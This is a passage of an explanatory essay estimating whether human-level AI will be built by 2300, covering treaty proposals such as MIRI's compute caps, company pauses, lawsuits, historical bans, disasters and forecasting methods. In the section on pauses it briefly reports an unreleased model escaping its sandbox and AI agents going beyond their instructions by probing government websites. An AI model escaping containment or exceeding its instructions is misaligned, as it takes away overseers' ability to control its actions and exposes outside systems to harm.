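This is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but a weaker one against two countries stopping together. Suppose a government gives a score of 3 to a world in which it and its rival both stop, 1 to a world in which both race, and 0 to stopping while the rival races. If it gives racing alone a 4, it will race whatever it expects the rival to do. But a government that feared losing control of its own AI might give racing alone only a 2. If p is the probability that the rival stops, then

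stopping is worth 3p

racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

and stopping is better whenever p is more than one half. A frightened enough government therefore has reason to stop, provided it can be fairly confident that its rival has stopped too.

### What campaigners have proposed

The best-known call for a stop is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published on 22 October 2025. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories that day, including Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton. The number later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories want a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The length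 of the ban is therefore unknown, and it would be permanent only if those conditions were never met. It would not cover a machine that only matched an average adult.

Treaty drafts go into more detail. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Two later drafts are linked to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book's website offers *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an illustration, with a warning that its writers are not policymakers. MIRI staff then published a fuller version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would begin with the United States and China, each with a veto, and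 other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main terms:

- Training: nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing one further. Anything above 10^22 needs approval and monitoring.
- Chips: owners must move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site. Inspectors also watch chip factories and sales.
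- Research: an international body controls or prohibits work on better AI chips, much more efficient training, and training spread across many sites.
- Enforcement: members can demand inspections at short notice and impose sanctions. As a last resort, they can launch cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence.
- Withdrawal: a country must give a year's notice, and the others may use that year to make sure it can't build superintelligence after it leaves.

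Although the agreement is about superintelligence, it would also stop anyone from building human-level AI with current methods. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as the agreement would allow, and by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP. The agreement might not cover brain emulation, because running a copied brain is not training. But a human emulation might need 20,000 GPUs, so inspectors would at least know about it.

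### Could a treaty last?

The main argument that a treaty could work is that chips are easier to control than software, which is easy to copy and hide. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The proposed limits on chips and training also support each other. Sixteen H100s, the chip limit, would take five years to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP if they ran at 40% of full speed, a typical rate for large training runs. Someone who hid 1,000 chips, or one in 20,000 of those sold by the end of 2025, could reach that limit in a month but would need 40 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

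These margins would shrink if computation kept getting cheaper. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost $500,000 in 29 years. If researchers also halve the amount of computation the run needs each year, its cost will fall that far in eight years. A lasting ban therefore has to slow research as well as training, and research is much harder to police because people can develop new ideas without a factory. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who led the work on the MIRI agreement, acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify, particularly when inspectors have to tell dangerous AI from benign AI.

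Critics also object that governments lack the will to sign such a treaty. MIRI replies that the will to adopt a policy often appears suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss. It expects the United States and China to start with small steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then warn each other about large training runs, test verification methods and negotiate limits.

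A ban could plausibly begin this way, but it would have to last for centuries to defeat a claim about 2300. If a ban began in 2030 and had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving until 2300 would be 0.99^270, or about 7%. For an even chance of surviving, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.26%. One of MIRI's precedents, the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, ended in 2019. Countries could revive a collapsed AI ban, but only if nobody had built human-level AI in the meantime.

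### Pauses, a lawsuit and a refusal

OpenAI is so far the only developer to publicly halt its most advanced work. It paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), thought the companies might find it hard to agree.

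OpenAI announced a second pause later that month, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. It expected it would need to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

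Both pauses were short. OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause therefore lasted about four weeks at most. The company released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The pauses are evidence that a leading company will stop briefly when its own systems alarm it, but they did not bind anyone else.

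On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups rely on a California law against unfair competition. They list developing artificial general intelligence among the practices they consider unlawful, so the lawsuit covers human-level AI as well as superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*).

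The lawsuit would stop or delay development only if a court grants what the groups want. Even a complete victory would probably only delay it, because the ruling would bind five American companies, and a California judge has little power over the Chinese developers a few months behind them.

The US government has refused to join an international halt to AI development. In September President Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua reported in *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The same day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework to manage AI's risks. In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet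 Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Chinese President Xi Jinping called there for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but this was not an offer to stop developing it.

Trump's position doesn't stop or delay development, and it makes a treaty before 2029 unlikely. But it is poor evidence about later decades. Swenson reports that the Democrats, who want more regulation, won back control of Congress in November, and there will be nearly 70 more presidential terms before 2300.

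### Cloning, germ weapons and reactors

Human cloning is the most encouraging precedent for a ban. Scientists have known how to clone an adult mammal since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, and in 2018 Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned monkeys. Dozens of countries prohibit cloning babies, and there is no credible report that anyone has done it. But very few people want a cloned baby, and a country that bans cloning gives up no wealth or military power.

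Even a strong taboo can fail to prevent a first case. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, despite a broad consensus among scientists that it was too early to try. He went to prison, and the practice did not spread. A ban on human-level AI would have to prevent even the first case, because the ban would fail if a single project succeeded.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A government could also do AI research in secret after signing a ban, but the largest training runs would be harder to hide because they need data centres that use as much electricity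 as a city.

Nuclear power is closer to AI in commercial value. Several countries turned against it because of fear and high costs, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Japan shut down all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident but had begun to restart them by 2015, and China has kept building more. Each country could decide for itself, so opposition slowed the industry without ending it. Countries could also replace nuclear power with coal and gas, whereas a country that gave up human-level AI might have no comparable substitute.

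MIRI draws mostly on agreements about nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to only nine. But it came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first bomb, so it is evidence that countries can limit the spread of a technology, not that they can prevent its invention. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. MIRI's rules on withdrawal are meant to prevent this kind of exit.

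None of these restraints is much more than 50 years old. Japan's ban on building large ocean-going ships is a rare example of one that lasted for centuries, in a country that had cut itself off from most of the world. Its rulers imposed the ban in 1635 and lifted it in 1853, after American warships arrived. A ban on AI would have to cover every country capable of developing it, but if it did, no outside power would be left to break it.

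### If people stopped wanting it

People could also lose interest in building human-level AI. Twelve people had walked on the Moon by the end of 1972, but nobody has since, because the United States had won its race with the Soviet Union and further landings offered little return for the money. Something similar could happen to AI if companies found that machines well short of human level did everything their customers would pay for.

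People are less likely to lose interest in building human-level AI than in going to the Moon, because the abilities AI still lacks are valuable. An assistant that could learn a job over several months would be worth far more than one that forgot everything overnight. The possibility Chalmers raised, that most people lose interest, also wouldn't be enough to stop development. Every group able to build human-level AI would have to lose interest, and the number of such groups would grow as computation became cheaper.

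### Disasters that might set AI back

A disaster would make the claim about 2300 false only if it came before human-level AI and the damage lasted for centuries. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists how likely various disasters were by 2100, and published their median answers in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The table gives the superforecasters' estimate first, then the specialists'.

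| Cause | Kills at least a tenth of humanity | Causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4%, 8% | 0.07%, 0.55% |
| Engineered disease | 0.8%, 3% | 0.01%, 1% |
| AI | 2%, 12% | 0.4%, 3% |

Extinction would stop development. If the extinction risks from war and engineered disease continued at these rates until 2300, they would add up to about 0.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 5% on the specialists'. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. For the next hundred years, he put it at one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in 30 from engineered pandemics.

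Most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, mainly because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. That would leave about three billion people, roughly the world's population in 1960, when AI research had already begun.

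If human-level AI were 20 years of work away in 2030, a nuclear war that year would delay it past 2300 only by setting technology back to before about 1780, assuming the survivors rebuilt at the speed of the original history. With books and old machines to copy, they might rebuild twice as fast, and then they could start with the technology of 1530 and still build human-level AI by 2300. They might also be slower, since the philosopher William MacAskill warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that burning the coal that is still easy to reach would make a second industrial revolution harder. Still, a nuclear war is more likely to delay human-level AI by decades or a century than to prevent it until 2300.

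A pandemic kills people but leaves books and machines intact. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population around 1350, and Gutenberg was printing books a century later. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet OpenAI introduced GPT-3 during the pandemic's first few months. A much deadlier engineered disease could close chip factories for decades, but it would have to bring humanity close to extinction to delay human-level AI by centuries.

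A war over Taiwan is a more likely way to lose the factories. In an Atlantic Council survey published in 2025, 65% of the experts who responded expected China to try to take the island by force within ten years. That is the share of respondents, not the probability of an attack. Replacing Taiwan's skilled workers and suppliers could take longer than building new factories. A 15-year recovery would make many forecasts for the 2030s wrong, but it would only delay human-level AI. The greater danger is that the war might become nuclear.

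In the 2012 symposium, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that if superintelligence is likely, we are probably living in a simulation run by superintelligent beings, who may destroy us before we can threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations without watching them, and could take precautions that left them little to fear from any one simulation. The destruction Prinz describes could also happen after human-level AI but before superintelligence, in which case it would not prevent human-level AI.

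Many warnings about AI itself have the same timing problem. Swenson reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". A disaster caused by human-level AI could not prevent human-level AI from being built, because the AI would already exist.

A disaster caused by weaker AI could happen before human-level AI is built. If weaker AI helped someone make a deadly virus or shut down power grids, the direct damage would probably be temporary, as with an ordinary pandemic or war. The disaster might do more to stop development by frightening governments into a ban. But such fear can fade within a lifetime. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and in 2025 their government approved a bill to bring it back.

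## Put a probability on the claim

A lasting ban or a nuclear war could keep anyone from building human-level AI even if people were able to build it. A forecaster therefore has to keep three probabilities apart:

- the chance that people are able to build human-level AI at all, however long it takes
- the chance that they build it by a given date if nothing interferes
- the chance that they build it by that date, allowing for wars, bans and everything else

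If the date is 2300, the probability of the equivalence premise is the chance that people build human-level AI with no interference. None of the three probabilities can be higher than the one above it. Someone might answer 95%, 90% and 80% for 2300, and 95%, 50% and 35% for 2040. Interference lowers the 2040 forecast more because a ten-year setback can be enough to miss that date.

"If nothing interferes" is easy to misread. Imagine 100 possible futures. In 80 of them, people would build human-level AI by the deadline if left alone, and in 20 they wouldn't. Suppose that governments become alarmed and stop the work in 30 of the 80, but don't intervene in any of the 20. A forecaster who counts only the 70 futures without interference will find human-level AI in 50 of them, or 71%. But the premise is about what people would do if left alone, so its probability is 80%. The 71% is too low because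 governments intervened only in futures where the work would have succeeded.

### When several routes could work

Suppose, for illustration, that machine learning has a 0.6 chance of producing human-level AI by some date, brain emulation 0.5 and artificial evolution 0.3. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.86

If emulation and evolution work only in futures where machine learning also works, the chance that at least one route works is 0.6, the same as for machine learning alone.

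The real figure is probably somewhere in between. All three routes need a great deal of computing power, and all would fail if the mind were non-physical and nobody could reproduce its effects. Progress on one can also help another, as when brain mappers use trained networks to trace neurons. But their main difficulties differ: emulation lacks recordings of living brains, artificial evolution lacks enough computing power, and machine learning works poorly on tasks whose results nobody can check.

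We can allow for this by estimating the shared obstacles separately. If there is a 20% chance of an obstacle that blocks every route, the original figures already include that risk, so without the obstacle they rise to 0.75, 0.625 and 0.375. The chance that at least one route works is then 0.94, and the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.94, or 0.75. Adding a fourth route as good as artificial evolution would raise this only to 0.77, while halving the risk of a shared obstacle would raise it to 0.85.

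### Ten steps to 0.4%

Alternative routes raise the total probability, but each necessary step lowers it, because all the steps have to succeed. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known forecast built from necessary steps. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They entered it in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance at between about 10% and 45%.

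They used "transformative AGI" to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already deployed on a large scale. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Progress is promising, but nobody knows how to do it |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | Many skills take people years of practice, one attempt after another |
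| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | A brain's work takes a lot of computation, and chips improve too slowly |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | Robots still fail at basic tasks |
| Chips and power grow massively | 46% | The work might need 100,000 silicon wafers or a billion |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | Governments will act when jobs are at risk |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | An advanced system might advise people to slow down |
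| War doesn't derail it | 70% | Severe war has a 40% chance, and three in four such wars would cause too long a delay |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | Natural and engineered diseases each carry a 5% risk |
| Depression doesn't derail it | 95% | A depression has a 10% chance, and half would cause too long a delay |

The last five are defeaters in Chalmers's sense. Multiplying the two halves of the table separately gives

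0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 ≈ 0.011

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38

and together they come to 0.4%. With every war, ban and pandemic removed, the estimate is still only about 1%.

That 1% depends heavily on what counts as success. Replacing most workers takes robots, low running costs and enormous numbers of chips, but a single expensive machine that did an average adult's desk work would satisfy the equivalence premise. Without those three steps, the first half of the table gives human-level AI a 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, chance by 2043 if nothing interferes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for expensive AI as intelligent as people that advises governments and writes best-selling books by then, but they don't count it as transformative.

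### The trouble with long chains

Almost any forecast looks unlikely when split into enough steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined probability of 11%, and ten steps at 90% have 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a method like theirs "is almost fated to produce low odds", and they name two ways it can go wrong.

One mistake is to forget that a step might have an alternative. The other is to forget that each later probability should assume the earlier steps succeeded. Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of the Republican presidential nomination illustrates the second mistake. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five such stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be higher than 50%. If Silver had given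 the first stage 50% and each later one 80%, the answer would have been 16%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they avoided both mistakes. They kept the steps general, so that no particular design had to work, and they raised their probabilities for cheap chips and new factories because people would want them once AGI was invented. They also applied the same method to 2100 and got 41%, or 57% without the derailments. This is a good answer to the objection that the method can only give tiny numbers.

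Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are less convincing on how the steps affect one another. Finding the algorithms early would improve the odds of nearly every later step. If researchers find them in 2028 rather than 2041, there are 13 more years to lower costs and build factories, AI can help with both, and there is less time for a war or depression to happen first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that readers who expect AGI within five or ten years should substantially lower their estimates of the derailment risks, but their own figures assume it would come near the end of the period. They also argue that less-than-transformative AI probably won't speed things up much, because steam engines and computers took decades to have their full effect.

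### What has happened to the ten steps

Three and a half years later, some of these steps look easier. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave faster learning 40% because people acquire skills by practising in sequence. An AI chef, for example, can't bake a hundred soufflés one at a time, improving after each, any faster than a person can. They thought training AI chemists and lawyers at human speed could take until 2073. Since then, models have learned in months to do a skilled programmer's work, by training on text and practising many tasks in parallel. This is strong evidence that AI can quickly learn work a program can check, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same with skills people pick up on the job.

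The cost estimate has fared worse. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, and that a human-level system would cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware. The average result in OpenAI's October release of mathematics took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service that launched at $200 a month. Research mathematics is only one kind of mental work, but it would be odd if ordinary office work needed far more computation.

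Chip production has also kept growing quickly. Cheap general-purpose robots remain the least tested of the technical steps, and the premise doesn't need them.

No war, ban, pandemic or depression has derailed AI so far, but this is weak evidence for or against the estimates. If the combined risk were spread evenly over the years to 2043, the chance of no derailment by now would have been 84%.

### Current forecasts answer different questions

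Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they have different milestones in mind. The table gives four recent forecasts and the 2023 estimate.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate | Date and method | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | November 2026, trends and a model | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
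| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026, personal judgement | None reported |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than strong professionals in every desk occupation | Median 2050 | April and May 2026, panel of experts | It happens before 2100 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper than workers at every task | Median 2047 | October 2023, survey | No major disruption to science |
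| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI doing nearly all valuable work at human cost | 0.4% by 2043 | 2023, ten factors multiplied | None |

All five milestones are harder for AI to reach than the ability to do an average adult's desk work, so anyone who accepts one of these forecasts should expect human-level AI in Chalmers's sense at least as early.

Lifland and colleagues, who work for the AI Futures Project, give the earliest dates. They estimated from METR's November report that help from AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. They then used several methods to predict when AI could replace the best human AI researchers, and most of the answers fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the evidence behind it concerns one company. METR's report influenced the forecast most, and another method extends figures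 that Anthropic published. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the total speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other people who changed their forecasts in response to the same report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. If METR's estimate turned out to be wrong, many of these forecasts would be wrong too.

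Their forecast is close to the "if nothing interferes" kind, although it excludes only deliberate slowdowns. Oscar shows how to add them back in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, a LessWrong post of 8 December 2026. Forecasters at the Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that governments or companies would deliberately slow progress and delay expert-beating AI by a year or more. Adding their estimates to the forecast makes its median seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether such AI is close or distant, but people are more likely to demand one when it is close.

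Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Patel's podcast on 27 November, usually expects slower AI progress than others in these debates. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

### Reading a conditional median

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI even later. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The headline median year of 2050 assumes that this happens, so it makes the panel's forecast look earlier than it is.

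To remove the condition, multiply by 0.8:

| By | If it happens this century | Allowing for the chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This conversion is rough because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. The panel also answered before an OpenAI model settled the Navier-Stokes problem in September and before METR's November report.

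### How much a survey can tell

The largest survey of AI researchers had 2,778 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Its median date for machines that beat workers at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Sarma and colleagues report that its date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Very little about the technology can justify a 69-year gap between such similar milestones, so the respondents can't have had a settled view of either. Rewording a question can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

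Survey forecasts also depend on the analysts' choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gave only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts had to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps take judgement.

Experts did not always move towards earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey in 2019, the year before GPT-3 appeared, that went back to people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

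Surveys like these are useful evidence that informed people don't think human-level AI is absurd or centuries away, but they give little support to any prediction of the decade in which it will arrive.

### Recent forecasts have been too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the next 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were too optimistic, but what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

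Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI did so less than two years later. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The event happened, so that forecast wasn't wrong, but 60% over 15 years is only about 6% a year.

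*AI 2027*, a well-known and detailed forecast published in 2025, erred the other way. It described a takeoff to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later revised the figure to about 75%.

These results weaken the argument that progress will slow down soon because forecasts about AI are usually hype. But test scores and company revenue are easier to predict than the arrival of human-level AI, and we may learn little about office work from a forecasting error about mathematics. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

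### The older failures

Chalmers listed four dated predictions in 2010. Good's for 2000 and Yudkowsky's for 2021 have failed. Vinge's and Kurzweil's both run to 2030 and are still open.

A sceptic can add many more failures from related fields. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions about self-driving cars, the earliest from 1940. By 2023, 27 had proved too optimistic, and the dates for the other four hadn't yet passed. Tesla's chief executive made seven of the 27, so they are far from independent, and car makers had an incentive to sound confident. Yet by 2025 Waymo was selling about 250,000 driverless rides a week. Although the predictions were unreliable about when the cars would arrive, their failure was bad evidence that nobody could build them.

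A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much a long run of failure should count. Start with no opinion about the yearly chance of success, then observe T years of failure. The chance of at least one success in the next n years is

n / (T + n + 1)

AI research has been an organised field since 1956, which gives 70 years without human-level AI. From that record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 14/85 (16%) chance of success by 2040 and a 274/345 (79%) chance by 2300. The rule assumes success was as likely in 1960 as in 2026 and ignores every sign of progress, so it isn't enough on its own. But it shows that the failures so far are strong evidence against human-level AI arriving in the next few years and only weak evidence against it arriving within centuries.

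### A calculation for 2300

The table shows the combined probability for 2300 under doubtful, middling and confident inputs. The chances for the three routes assume that no shared obstacle exists.

| | Doubtful | Middling | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks every route | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| Machine learning works | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Brain emulation works | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Artificial evolution works | 10% | 20% | 30% |
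| **The equivalence premise is true** | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| No defeater stops it until 2300 | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| **Human-level AI exists by 2300** | 52% | 81% | 93% |

These inputs are judgements, but the evidence constrains them. The arguments that human-level AI is impossible all have serious faults, so justifying a high chance of a shared obstacle would take a new argument. Machine learning gets the highest chance of the three routes because it has come furthest, and artificial evolution gets the lowest because it would take so much computation. The chance of a lasting defeater is fairly small because a ban would have to hold for centuries and survivors of most disasters could rebuild.

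In the middling column, dropping both emulation and evolution lowers the probability of the premise from 90% to 81%. Dropping machine learning lowers it to 65%, so someone who thinks today's methods won't lead to human-level AI can still consider the premise more likely than not.
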